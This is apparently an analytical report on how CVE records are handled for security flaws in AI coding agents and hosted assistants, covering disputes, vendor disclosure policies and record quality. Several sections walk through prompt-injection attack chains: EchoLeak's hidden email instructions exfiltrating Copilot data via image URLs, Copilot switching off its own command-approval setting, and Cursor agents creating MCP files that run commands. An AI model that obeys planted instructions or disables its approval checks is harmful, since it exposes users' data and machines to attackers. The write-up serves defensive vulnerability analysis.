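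Phoenix Security showed the basic attack working on the latest version. According to its post, Anthropic replied that the tool was "working as designed" and that the -p option leaves trust decisions to whoever runs the automation. The rule on well-documented changes by an authorised user favours Anthropic, since the user chooses to run the tool with -p and the help text includes an instruction to use that option only in trusted directories.

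Phoenix Security objects that the person running the automation cannot verify the settings. But it also advises generating them from a trusted source and not using the option on outsiders' changes, so operators do have ways to protect themselves. It also points out that since 2020 Git has had seven CVEs related to its credential helper, which Anthropic had offered as a comparison. As Phoenix Security describes them, those flaws involved malformed addresses, stray characters and credentials going to the wrong place. None was simply that Git runs the helper command in its settings, so the comparison supports Anthropic more than Phoenix Security suggests.

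A better objection is that one warning in the help text may not make the risk "well-documented". Reviewing strangers' code is an obvious use for an automated coding agent, and the person setting it up may never read the warning.

The disagreement over CVE-2026-35020 is about what an attacker must already control. Phoenix Security sent Anthropic eight scenarios in which an attacker could set the variable without already being able to run code, for example through a repository's configuration file or a build system's settings. VulnCheck's notice calls this a level of access that "they consider" equivalent to running code. "They" probably means Anthropic, so it is unclear whether VulnCheck agreed or was only reporting the vendor's view.

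Phoenix Security and VulnCheck disagree about whether CVE-2026-35021 can be triggered in normal use. Phoenix Security reports that both of its test attacks worked and that a developer would trigger the flaw by opening a maliciously named file through the tool's editor. VulnCheck says in its notice that normal use can't reach the vulnerable code. Phoenix Security's post includes a log of CVE-2026-35022 being exploited in the released program but no such log for CVE-2026-35021, and VulnCheck doesn't explain how it reached its conclusion, so an outsider can't tell from these documents who is right.

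VulnCheck also handled the disputed tag on CVE-2026-35021 poorly. The April record had the tag but not the explanation that the rules require, and nothing in the revision history suggests that this requirement was new in August. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021* showed "Disputed" and VulnCheck's CVSS 4.0 score of 8.4, so a reader would have learned that somebody objected, but not who or why.

Some databases also kept the old scores after the rejection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the reason for the rejection but still rates the flaw "High". In July, nearly six weeks after VulnCheck withdrew CVE-2026-35022, OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) still listed it as critical. Anyone who gets an alert for a contested ID should check the CVE Program's record before acting on the score.

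### Vendors as judges of their own flaws

A vendor has reasons to refuse an ID, since a record can bring a high score, scanner alerts and questions from customers. But the vendor usually knows the product best, including whether an attacker can reach a particular piece of code. Outsiders have interests too. Phoenix Security's post ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration, and a published CVE is a useful credential for any researcher.

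Careless assignment creates problems for open-source maintainers. In a November 2025 post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), a developer of Kamailio, an open-source telephony server, complained about incentives to "file a CVE for your CV". People then report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, and others spend time assessing them before finding out that they can ignore them. In the developer's account, the damage from a published record is hard to reverse, and a direct message from the CNA would have helped start a dialogue, provided the project could confirm that the message was genuine.

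The Claude Code records support that last point. VulnCheck published a score of 9.8 three days after the vendor had rejected the report, took 53 days to withdraw it, and could not make other databases do the same. A wrongful refusal also does harm, but the harm is much harder to see because users get no warning and there is no record to count. A low number of disputes is therefore weak evidence that vendors rarely refuse valid reports.

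Letting the vendor decide first and someone else make the final decision is a sensible compromise. Anthropic wasn't a CNA in April, so it had no right of first refusal over the three reports. If Phoenix Security submitted them today, Anthropic would decide first. If it refused them after the claims were public, they would go to a Root, and VulnCheck could not assign the IDs itself. That might have prevented the 9.8 score, but only if the Root had been able to test the claims properly. The system is weaker for flaws that aren't public, because the researcher has to start a dispute that has no deadline, against a vendor that knows much more about the product.

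Some CVE records stay disputed permanently, whoever decides. The CVE Board discussed these records in October 2025, according to the CVE Program. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make a final determination. Others saw more value in the current policy of presenting both sides in the record, so that users can decide based on their own circumstances. The Board did not settle the question but asked a working group to list all open disputed records.

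The rejection of CVE-2026-35022 was reasonable under the rules, but it also removed the description of a real danger to anyone running Claude Code automatically on strangers' code. A disputed record with a proper explanation could have warned those operators and included Anthropic's response. But it would probably also have kept the 9.8 severity score in customers' scanners, even for customers who never use the -p option.

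## Recording flaws in hosted assistants that customers cannot patch

Users of Claude Code can respond to a flaw by installing an update or changing a setting. The vendor of a hosted assistant often fixes a flaw before customers hear of it, and then has to decide whether to publish a CVE record. Microsoft, Google Cloud and OpenAI have each published a policy on this, and OpenAI's differs sharply from the other two.

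### Microsoft's promise for critical cloud flaws

On 27 June 2024 Microsoft promised to issue CVE IDs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, even when customers did not need to install a patch or take any other action. Customers were increasingly relying on the cloud, and Microsoft argued that being open about flaws it had found and fixed would help the company and its partners learn from them. The promise also fitted its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme whose aims include more transparency and a faster response to vulnerabilities.

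Microsoft also cited the CVE Program's new rules, which were due to take effect six weeks later. Under what is now rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or risk assessment by anyone other than the CNA or the supplier. Microsoft drew attention to the "or", which means that a flaw that could cause significant harm meets the rule even if the vendor fixes it on its own servers and customers have nothing to do.

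The rule is a recommendation, and the CNA decides what counts as significant harm. But the second condition is broad because it includes risk assessment as well as action. If a company's email assistant could have sent its contracts to a stranger, the company has no update to install, but it may need to find out whether anyone received them.

Microsoft's promise covers only flaws in hosted services that it rates critical, however many customers a lower-rated flaw affects. That rating is Microsoft's own and doesn't match the CVSS "critical" band of 9.0 to 10. Microsoft's first example, CVE-2024-35260, could have let a logged-in attacker run code over a network through a flaw in Dataverse, a hosted database for business applications. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-35260* (2024) gives it a base score of 8.0, which is "high". Microsoft therefore decides which flaws reach the threshold, and outsiders can't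 check its decisions on the flaws it never publishes.

### The action column and the hosted-service tag

Security teams already have more vulnerabilities than they can handle, and reading and dismissing a record takes time even when they don't need to act on it. Microsoft acknowledged that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on the new records, so it let them filter the records out.

Microsoft added a column to its Security Update Guide, the website where it lists vulnerabilities, showing whether each one requires customer action. It also added a type of note to the guide's API so that customers' own tools could apply the same filter. The CVE record itself would carry the exclusively-hosted-service tag. Microsoft published the Dataverse record on the day of the announcement, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-35260* (2024) shows the tag on it. In the advisory, which GCVE's *CVE-2024-35260 Microsoft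 Dataverse Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reproduces, Microsoft told users that it had "fully mitigated" the flaw and was publishing the CVE for transparency.

Microsoft said it would use the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag to show that customers did not need to act, but the CVE Program's rule 5.1.11.1 bases the tag on where the product runs. A CNA must use it when all the known products in the record exist only as fully hosted services, and must not use it if the flaw also affects software on customers' premises.

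The two definitions usually give the same result, but a flaw in a hosted service can still leave customers with work to do. In June 2026 Google disclosed that users of Firebase Studio, its hosted development environment, could have downloaded other customers' source code. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google had already fixed the flaw and customers did not need to act, though those who had stored API keys in their workspaces might choose to replace them. In February a Google notice had described a flaw in a Python package for Vertex AI, its AI platform, as being "on Exclusively-Hosted-Service" but also told customers to update the package. The tag indicates where a product runs, so a security team still needs to read the advisory to find out whether to act.

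The filter also depends on other databases including the tag. The CVE Program advises its members to show tags when they display records, and GCVE does. But INCIBE's entry for EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw, lists a critical score and a product name without indicating that the product is a hosted service. Customers who work from Microsoft's guide can easily hide such records, but those who get alerts from elsewhere may have to open each one.

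### The policies of Google Cloud and OpenAI

Google Cloud made a similar promise in late 2024. Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* that it would assign CVE IDs to critical flaws in its products even when customers had no patch to deploy, publish the details in its security bulletins, and use the same tag to mark flaws that required no action. Amazon Web Services was already issuing CVE IDs for flaws in its cloud products. The announcement concerned Google Cloud, so it may not cover the Gemini assistant in Google's consumer products.

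By contrast, OpenAI "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" under its policy of 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), though it generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software that it distributes. The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, and a flaw must be exploitable and important to receive an ID.

OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. This agrees with the general CNA Rules, since a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text has no security impact. The exclusion shouldn't rule out an injection flaw that leaks a user's files, because the policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. If the flaw were in ChatGPT's servers, OpenAI normally wouldn't assign a CVE ID, because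 it excludes server-side flaws. It normally would assign one if an outside researcher reported the same weakness in a program that users install on their laptops from OpenAI.

The server-side exclusion comes close to breaking rule 4.2.3, which forbids a CNA from refusing an ID solely because of the type of technology and gives "cloud" as an example. OpenAI could reply that "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and that its actual criterion is whether users need to act. The advice to disclose flaws that could cause significant harm is also only a "should". The policy is therefore hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rules, but it doesn't clearly break them.

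OpenAI's refusal would not necessarily be final either. If the flaw were already public, a Root could still have another CNA assign the ID.

### Whether no-action records are worth publishing

OpenAI's policy gives no reason for leaving out server-side flaws, but there is a reasonable case for it. People mainly use the register to find and fix vulnerable software, and customers have nothing to find or fix in a service the vendor has already repaired. The register is already growing fast, and every record that needs no response makes the others slightly harder to find. A hosted assistant may also change daily, so a record may describe an outdated version by the time it appears.

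The argument for publishing these flaws is that customers can protect themselves in ways other than patching. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* discusses a batch of advisories from May 2026, five of which had the maximum severity score of 10. Customers had no updates to install, but they could check their logs, review who had access to what, and look for websites that business teams had built without telling the security team. One affected product was Power Pages, Microsoft's hosted website builder. Attackers had exploited an earlier Power Pages flaw, CVE-2025-24989, before Microsoft fixed it. CISA added that flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which only includes flaws with CVE IDs.

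OpenAI says it assigns IDs because they help the company and the security community track an issue and ensure that global databases recognise it. Both benefits apply to a flaw in a hosted assistant, so they also support publishing.

Microsoft's approach is better, although its filter works imperfectly. Customers can look up a record only if the vendor publishes it, and those who don't need it can hide it. The complaint about wasted time is a good reason to mark these records clearly and include enough detail for readers to dismiss them quickly.

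### How EchoLeak reached the register

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak this data by emailing the user. They named the flaw EchoLeak. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the researchers told Microsoft at the time and kept the details private until it had fixed the flaw.

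Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack for Aim Labs. The attacker sends an email containing instructions that seem meant for the recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector doesn't flag them. When the user later asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions, Copilot retrieves the email along with the user's own material and follows the instructions. It puts sensitive information in the URL of an image in its answer. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends that information to the attacker.

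Microsoft had also built Copilot to remove external links and load images only from approved domains. The researchers found a link format that Copilot didn't remove and a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain that would pass the request on to the attacker.

EchoLeak qualifies for a CVE ID because an outsider could obtain confidential data. According to Ravia, that data could include anything Copilot had available while answering, such as the chat history and any files it had retrieved. Bypassing the detector would not normally qualify on its own under the current rule on imperfect detection.

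News reports called the attack "zero-click" because the user didn't have to open a link or an attachment, but the user did have to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject from the attacker's email. The attacker could make such a match more likely by writing a long email covering many subjects an employee might ask about.

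The fix took about four months. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first remediation work to April 2025 and the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft reserved the CVE ID on 9 April and published the record on 11 June. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) appeared about 80 minutes before the record, because Aim had given *Fortune* an exclusive. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to take any action.

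Waiting to publish until after the fix was sensible, since earlier publication would have told attackers about a working method. It's less clear whether customers could have protected themselves in the meantime. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack. But on its public page *EchoLeak*, Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and says organisations can tell Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, which would explain the difference if the setting arrived with the fix.

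"No action required" meant only that customers didn't have to do anything to fix the EchoLeak flaw. Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar told SC Media that organisations should defend against similar attacks by stopping tools like Copilot from reading external email. A customer could reasonably want to do this after reading about the flaw.

### EchoLeak's record, field by field

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record together with additions from other organisations. In November 2026 its main fields were as follows.

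| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Published |
| Assigning CNA | Microsoft |
| Title | M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability |
| Description | One sentence saying that "Ai command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network |
| Affected product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, version "-" |
| Weakness type | CWE-74, injection |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft |
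| Tag | exclusively-hosted-service |
| References | Microsoft's advisory and Aim Security's page |
| CISA's assessment | No known exploitation, possible to automate, total technical impact |

The description omits the email, the data at risk and the way the data left the company. It also doesn't include the term "prompt injection", so someone searching the register for that term would miss the record. The CVE Program advises CNAs to include enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones. The missing details caused no practical difficulty in June 2025, when there were few similar vulnerabilities to confuse with EchoLeak.

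In March 2026, Microsoft published CVE-2026-26133. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) shows that the record had the same title and description as EchoLeak's, except that Microsoft had corrected "Ai" to "AI". Only the other fields distinguish the two flaws. The later flaw also affected Copilot's Android app, so its record gives version numbers and has no hosted-service tag. Users had to update the app.

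The hyphen in EchoLeak's version field doesn't help a customer who wants to search old logs. The CNA Rules allow a record to identify affected products by date, as Amazon did for Kiro Web, so Microsoft could have given the date of its fix in May. Instead, a customer has to get the month from Aim Labs or from Reddy and Gujral, and nobody has published when Copilot first became vulnerable.

Microsoft appears to have changed the weakness type after publication. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified on 4 August 2025, lists CWE-77 (command injection). The CVE record now lists CWE-74, the broader category that includes CWE-77. Microsoft last edited its part of the record on 20 February 2026, so it probably made the change by then, but the record doesn't explain why.

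Analysts should normally use CWE-74 only when nothing more specific fits, so the change looks like a step backwards. One argument for it is that the full name of CWE-74 refers to output that a downstream component uses, and in EchoLeak the browser acted on a web address in Copilot's output. But CWE-1426, which covers inadequate checking of a model's output, describes that fault more precisely. With CWE-1427, the entry for prompts, readers would at least have known that the attack involved a language model. Anyone who searches for prompt injection flaws under CWE-1427 won't find EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples.

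Microsoft labelled its advisory as both an advisory and a "patch", although customers had no patch to install. The CVE Program, not Microsoft, maintains the part of the record that links to Aim Security's page. Without that link, the record would link only to Microsoft's account. Microsoft also left out the optional credits field, so the record doesn't name the people who found the flaw.

GCVE's page also includes a notice in which Red Hat, which makes Linux and other business software, classifies its own product as unaffected. Red Hat may well have generated the notice automatically, but it supports the complaint about no-action records, because a company with no part in Copilot still had to process this record. The notice had reached its third version by March 2026.

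### Copilot records since EchoLeak

Microsoft has published many more Copilot records since then. stack.watch, which tracks vulnerabilities by product, lists 14 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* from 2026 up to 23 November, compared with one from 2025. The real total is higher because Microsoft files related flaws under several product names. For example, CVELogic's *microsoft 365_copilot_chat CVE Vulnerabilities* lists seven under "Copilot Chat", and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) concerns "Word Copilot". Combining the lists and removing duplicates gives at least 21 Copilot records in 2026. Product names can also inflate a count, as when stack.watch includes a 2021 Office app flaw that predates Copilot.

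It is much harder to say how many of these are injection flaws. The table lists EchoLeak and the nine records from 2026 that Microsoft describes as some form of command injection.

| Record | Published | Harm | What points to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | 11 June 2025 | Disclosure | Aim Labs' account of the attack |
| CVE-2026-26133 | 13 March 2026 | Disclosure | The phrase "AI command injection" |
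| CVE-2026-24299 | 19 March 2026 | Disclosure | "Command injection" |
| CVE-2026-26129 | 7 May 2026 | Disclosure | "Command injection" |
| CVE-2026-26164 | 7 May 2026 | Disclosure | "Command injection" |
| CVE-2026-42827 | 22 May 2026 | Disclosure | "Command injection" |
| CVE-2026-42824 | 4 June 2026 | Disclosure | An account of Copilot following instructions in a link |
| CVE-2026-45497 | 4 June 2026 | Code execution | "Command injection" |
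| CVE-2026-42895 | 19 June 2026 | Tampering | "Command injection" |
| CVE-2026-85885 | 17 September 2026 | Elevated privileges | "Command injection" |

"Command injection" is also the usual name for a much older kind of flaw, in which ordinary software runs a command containing an attacker's text. Some of the later records may describe that older kind, especially the one involving code execution. Microsoft may also have filed a prompt injection flaw under a different weakness, such as improper validation of input. The records therefore can't support a reliable count of injection flaws in Copilot. Only two of them have public accounts of Copilot obeying an attacker's instructions, and a third shares EchoLeak's wording.

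The second of those, CVE-2026-42824, had an effect similar to EchoLeak's but required the victim to click a link. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, explains in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that Copilot could treat text in the link as an instruction, search for data that the user was allowed to see, and put it into outgoing requests. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too, but ThaiCERT still advised administrators to look for unusual links to Copilot's search page, check for odd connections to Bing's image service, and review access permissions. A customer who had filtered out every no-action record would have missed the reason to make these checks.

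The record for CVE-2026-42824 does not by itself contain enough information to make those checks. Its description is identical to those of CVE-2026-24299, CVE-2026-26164 and CVE-2026-42827. Eight Copilot records, including EchoLeak's, share the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability".

### Whether the vendors have kept to their policies

Microsoft has kept its promise to publish records for flaws in hosted assistants even when customers have nothing to do. In May 2026 it disclosed three Copilot flaws on one day after fixing them on its servers. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) calls them critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26129* (2026) gives one of them a base score of 7.5. As with Dataverse, Microsoft seems to have relied on its own severity rating when deciding to publish. Some Copilot flaws listed on stack.watch have scores as low as 5.3,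 so Microsoft may now be publishing more than it promised, though a CVSS score alone can't confirm that.

Labels for flaws in hosted services can be inconsistent. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers seven records from April to July 2026 and uses separate labels for flaws in a hosted service ("hosted") and flaws that require nothing from customers ("no action"). Five records have both labels. CVE-2026-50517 has only "hosted" and CVE-2026-54130 has only "no action", although both are for the same hosted product. The difference may be an error in the tracker, but a customer who filtered on only one label would have handled the two records differently.

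Google Cloud also appears to publish more than it promised. Between 26 August and 28 October 2026, it issued nine bulletins with CVE IDs for flaws that it had already fixed in its own hosted services and that required no customer action. Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* rates five of them critical and four high. Most of the nine include the date of the fix, which is more useful than the hyphen Microsoft gives. Some bulletins came out long after the fix. Google fixed a flaw in a service that connects applications on 11 December 2025 but did not publish the bulletin until 4 September 2026, when many customers may have already deleted the relevant logs.

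At least one flaw appears to lack a CVE ID. On 2 September Google published a critical bulletin about a missing permission check that let an attacker impersonate accounts in other customers' projects. The main bulletin lists no ID, although it refers readers to a product page that may contain one.

None of the 64 bulletins that Google Cloud published between 20 February and 28 October 2026 describes a prompt injection flaw in Gemini. Google may still have kept its promise, because it may have found no critical injection flaw in a Google Cloud product during those months, or it may have disclosed flaws in other versions of Gemini elsewhere. But a customer comparing the two companies' records could easily conclude that Copilot is far more vulnerable than Gemini, when the difference may be in what each company publishes.

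OpenAI's policy would produce the same misleading comparison by design. If OpenAI fixed a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT on its servers, it would normally create no record under that policy, so the register would look as if the flaw had never existed.

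## Recording code execution flaws in Copilot, Cursor and other coding tools

Coding tools that developers install on their own machines suit the CVE list much better than hosted assistants do. A CVE record can list the affected versions, and under the CVE Program's rules it should also identify the fixed ones, so developers can tell whether they need to update.

A GitLab record from October 2026 shows how well this can work. A logged-in user could insert text into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent, which might then run commands that appeared to come from other users. The record, reproduced in the Common Weakness Enumeration listing, gives the affected versions for each of three release lines and recommends upgrading to 19.2.8, 19.3.5 or 19.4.2. Administrators who run GitLab on company servers only need to compare their version number with the record to see whether they are affected.

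Two other decisions are harder when the flaw is in a coding tool. The CNA has to work out which products to name, because the same agent may run inside several editors. It also has to work out how many flaws there are, because many companies have built agents with similar weaknesses.

### How Copilot could switch off its own approval step

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside several code editors. In agent mode, it can edit files and run commands, and it normally asks the developer for approval before running a command. CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw that let hidden text in a project disable this approval step.

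*GitHub Copilot*, a post by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes the flaw. He noticed that in VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval, saving each change to disk immediately instead of offering it for review. One of those files held the project's editor settings, where an experimental option could disable every confirmation. The ordinary release of VS Code included this option.

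The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker hides instructions in material that Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. The developer asks Copilot about that material, and Copilot follows the instructions and changes the settings file.
3. The new setting takes effect immediately, so Copilot stops asking before it runs commands.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

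Rehberger first made Copilot open the calculator, a traditional harmless proof of code execution, and then had it download malware and connect to a remote control server. Invisible instructions also worked, though less reliably.

The fault was in Copilot's ability to change the setting that controlled the approval step, not in the step itself. Rehberger found other files with the same problem, including one that defines automated tasks for the editor, and recommended that a person approve every file change.

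He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported the same flaw, and another researcher, Ari Marzouk, seems to have found it independently. All three discoveries share one ID because they concern the same vulnerability.

### The products named in the Copilot record

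Microsoft published the record on 12 August 2025 under CWE-77, command injection. The record identifies the affected product inconsistently, and Rehberger names yet another product in his report.

| Where | Product |
|---|---|
| Title and description | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio |
| Version data | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12 |
| NVD's product data | The same range of Visual Studio 2022 |
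| Rehberger's report | GitHub Copilot in VS Code |

The top two rows come from the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), and the NVD's data appears in GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

Visual Studio and VS Code are separate products with separate version numbers. Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 runs only on Windows, while Rehberger reports that his attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A scanner that relies on the version data would flag an old copy of Visual Studio but not VS Code, where Rehberger demonstrated the attack.

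The weakness most likely affected Copilot in both editors, and Microsoft listed only one. Microsoft may have thought a VS Code entry unnecessary if most copies update themselves, but the record gives no reason. Neither the record nor Rehberger gives a fixed version of VS Code, so developers can't learn from them which version is safe. Others have still treated the ID as relevant to VS Code. When GitHub published its own research on prompt injection through the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code, The Stack compared the possible code execution to CVE-2025-53773.

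The record meets the minimum requirement because it identifies one affected product. It names Copilot in the description but gives no Copilot version anywhere, so it falls short of the advice to identify products and versions well enough to distinguish the flaw from others. Microsoft last edited its part of the record in February 2026, and the version is still missing.

Anthropic handled a similar situation better in 2025. Its Claude Code extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors accepted connections from any web page the developer visited. The notice, reproduced in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, lists the affected versions separately for the VS Code extension (0.2.116 to 1.0.23) and the JetBrains plugin (0.1.1 to 0.1.8). Microsoft could have listed Visual Studio and VS Code in the same way.

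### Two flaws in one Cursor file

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI products to outside tools and data. A project can include a file that lists its MCP servers and the commands that start them, so anyone who controls this file may be able to run a command on the developer's computer. In August 2025, GitHub assigned IDs to two Cursor flaws involving this file.

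CVE-2025-54135, known as CurXecute, depends on prompt injection. According to GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor's agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, usually for configuration) but not to create one. If a project had no MCP file, hidden instructions could make the agent create one, and Cursor would run the attacker's command.

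CVE-2025-54136, known as MCPoison, lets an attacker run commands through Cursor without tricking a model. GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes a developer who approves a harmless MCP entry in a shared repository. A colleague, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, later replaces the entry with a malicious command. Cursor runs it without asking again because it treats the earlier approval as still valid.

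| | CurXecute | MCPoison |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to put text in front of the agent | Write access to a shared branch or to the developer's files |
| What goes wrong | The agent creates an MCP file without approval | Cursor applies an old approval to a changed entry |
| Cause | Prompt injection combined with a missing approval check | Misplaced trust in configuration |
| Fixed version in the record | 1.3.9 | 1.3 |

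Aim Labs, which also found EchoLeak, discovered CurXecute and reported it to Cursor on 7 July. According to SC Media, Aim Labs wrote that the agent's suggested edit reached the disk and triggered the command "even if the user rejects the suggestion". The record covers only the missing approval for new files. Someone checking the fix would want to test both cases.

Aim also gave the fixed version as 1.3, while the record lists 1.3.9. A developer who read the news coverage and updated only to 1.3 would still have been running a version the record lists as affected. Cursor had not yet posted its advisory when SC Media wrote its article, so readers could not check the vendor's notice. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, and 1.3.9 is safer to rely on.

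### Separate flaws and incomplete fixes

GitHub reserved the IDs for CurXecute and MCPoison at the same moment on 16 July 2025. It was right to assign two IDs, even though the flaws concern the same file and have the same result. Under rule 4.2.11, a CNA should assign different IDs to flaws that are "independently fixable", meaning that the vendor could fix one without fixing the other. Requiring approval for new files would not have stopped a colleague from swapping an approved entry, and asking again about changed entries would not have stopped the agent from creating a new file.

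CurXecute is less obviously a single flaw, but it fits the rules' description of one well enough. Cursor's advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, discusses chaining the flaw "with a separate prompt injection vulnerability", which suggests that the injection deserves its own ID. But the rules advise treating interdependent conditions as a single vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow happens first. Cursor had no reliable way to stop its agent from ever following hidden instructions, but it could stop the agent from creating the file, so there was one thing to fix.

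Under rule 4.2.12, a CNA that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single ID. A researcher who wants separate IDs should therefore explain how the vendor could fix each flaw without fixing the other.

A fix can also be incomplete, as apparently happened with Copilot. Intruder, a site that tracks discussion of vulnerabilities, reproduces a post of 27 November 2025 in which Marzouk says that he bypassed the fix for CVE-2025-53773 and that Microsoft had recently released another under CVE-2025-64660. This is Marzouk's own brief account, but it is consistent with Rehberger's warning that several other files posed the same danger.

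In such cases, Rule 4.2.8 lets the CNA either treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability with a new ID or keep using the old ID. For an installed product, I think a new ID is nearly always better because it produces a new alert. A developer who installed the August update would have seen the original alert clear. If Microsoft had only widened the version range in the old record, a company that had already closed the matter might not have looked again.

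However, the two records can look unrelated. The rules advise CNAs to explain how IDs and fixes relate when this would help, and the description or references are a suitable place to do so. Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-53773 doesn't mention CVE-2025-64660.

### Whether one ID could cover every coding agent

Copilot and Cursor had much the same design weakness, which let an agent write to a file that controlled what could run on the developer's computer. Both flaws stem from the fact that current language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so perhaps the register should have a single entry for the whole problem.

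Rule 4.2.14 covers products that use another product's functionality, and it requires a single CVE ID when there is no secure way to use that functionality. Every coding agent uses a language model, and hidden text can mislead any of these models. If there is no secure way to use a model, then Copilot, Cursor and other coding agents seem at first to share one vulnerability, which would get one ID.

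The argument fails because its claim about secure use is wrong, as the Cursor case shows. Fixing CurXecute required an approval check for new configuration files, not a better model. Since a secure option existed, rule 4.2.14 required a CVE ID for each vulnerable product.

A defender of the single ID could reply that approval checks depend on people reading what they approve. Michael Stepankin, who researched Copilot Chat at GitHub, found that even the most resistant model he tested could be reliably tricked, and he concluded that user attention remained critical. A coding agent also has to read strangers' code and run commands to be of much use, so nobody might want a completely safe one.

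That is a serious objection to calling any coding agent secure, but it doesn't change the number of CVE IDs. Rule 4.2.14 advises separate IDs when the CNA is uncertain whether a secure way exists, so a CNA can use a single ID only if it is sure that none does. A shared entry would also be useless to customers because it would have no fixed version. A developer who had updated Cursor to 1.3.9 would keep getting the same alert as one who had not.

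When products contain the same vulnerable code, however, a CNA must not assign more than one ID. Cursor and Windsurf are both built from VS Code's code, so a flaw in a part they both inherited would get one ID, with each affected product listed in the record. The rule wouldn't cover agents that each company wrote for itself, even if every agent misused the same inherited feature.

### What CNAs did with IDEsaster

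In six months of testing in 2025, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. He named the collection IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code. Marzouk told the site that "multiple universal attack chains" affected every AI editor he tested.

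By December 2025, 24 of the flaws had CVE IDs. If CNAs had assigned one ID to each universal attack chain, there would probably have been only a handful. CNAs therefore seem to have mostly counted vulnerable products and separate fixes, as the rules require, although we can't tell from the total how each CNA decided.

More than half a dozen flaws had no CVE ID when the findings were published. Some requests may still have been pending, and some vendors may have refused. The total doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it would be wrong to treat every missing ID as a breach of the rules.

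A similar set of flaws, which did not require prompt injection, appeared in September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), eight flaws in seven coding agents let a repository's Git configuration run commands on the developer's computer. Git tracks changes to code, and the agents use it constantly. Rule 4.2.14 fits this case because Git is another product whose functionality the agents use. Four of the flaws had no patch at publication, but vendors had evidently found a way to fix the others. A secure way of using Git therefore exists, so each vulnerable agent should have its own CVE ID, whether or not it has been patched.

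Press coverage often describes such findings as one flaw, as in The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*. A developer who uses two of these agents should expect separate records and updates for each.

Sometimes the CNA also has to choose whether to assign a CVE to the agent or to whatever supplied the malicious text. Context7 is a service that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation through MCP. An attacker could place instructions in one of its features, and a connected agent that requested documentation could then steal passwords and delete files. In August 2026, VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-75130 to Context7 versions up to 2.1.2. This is reasonable because Context7 passed on the instructions without cleaning them. But the version data does not list the agents that followed the instructions, so a company that tracks only its coding agents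 would get no alert. The record also misspells the vendor, Upstash, as "Uptash", which could disrupt software that matches records by name.

### Claude Code's published records

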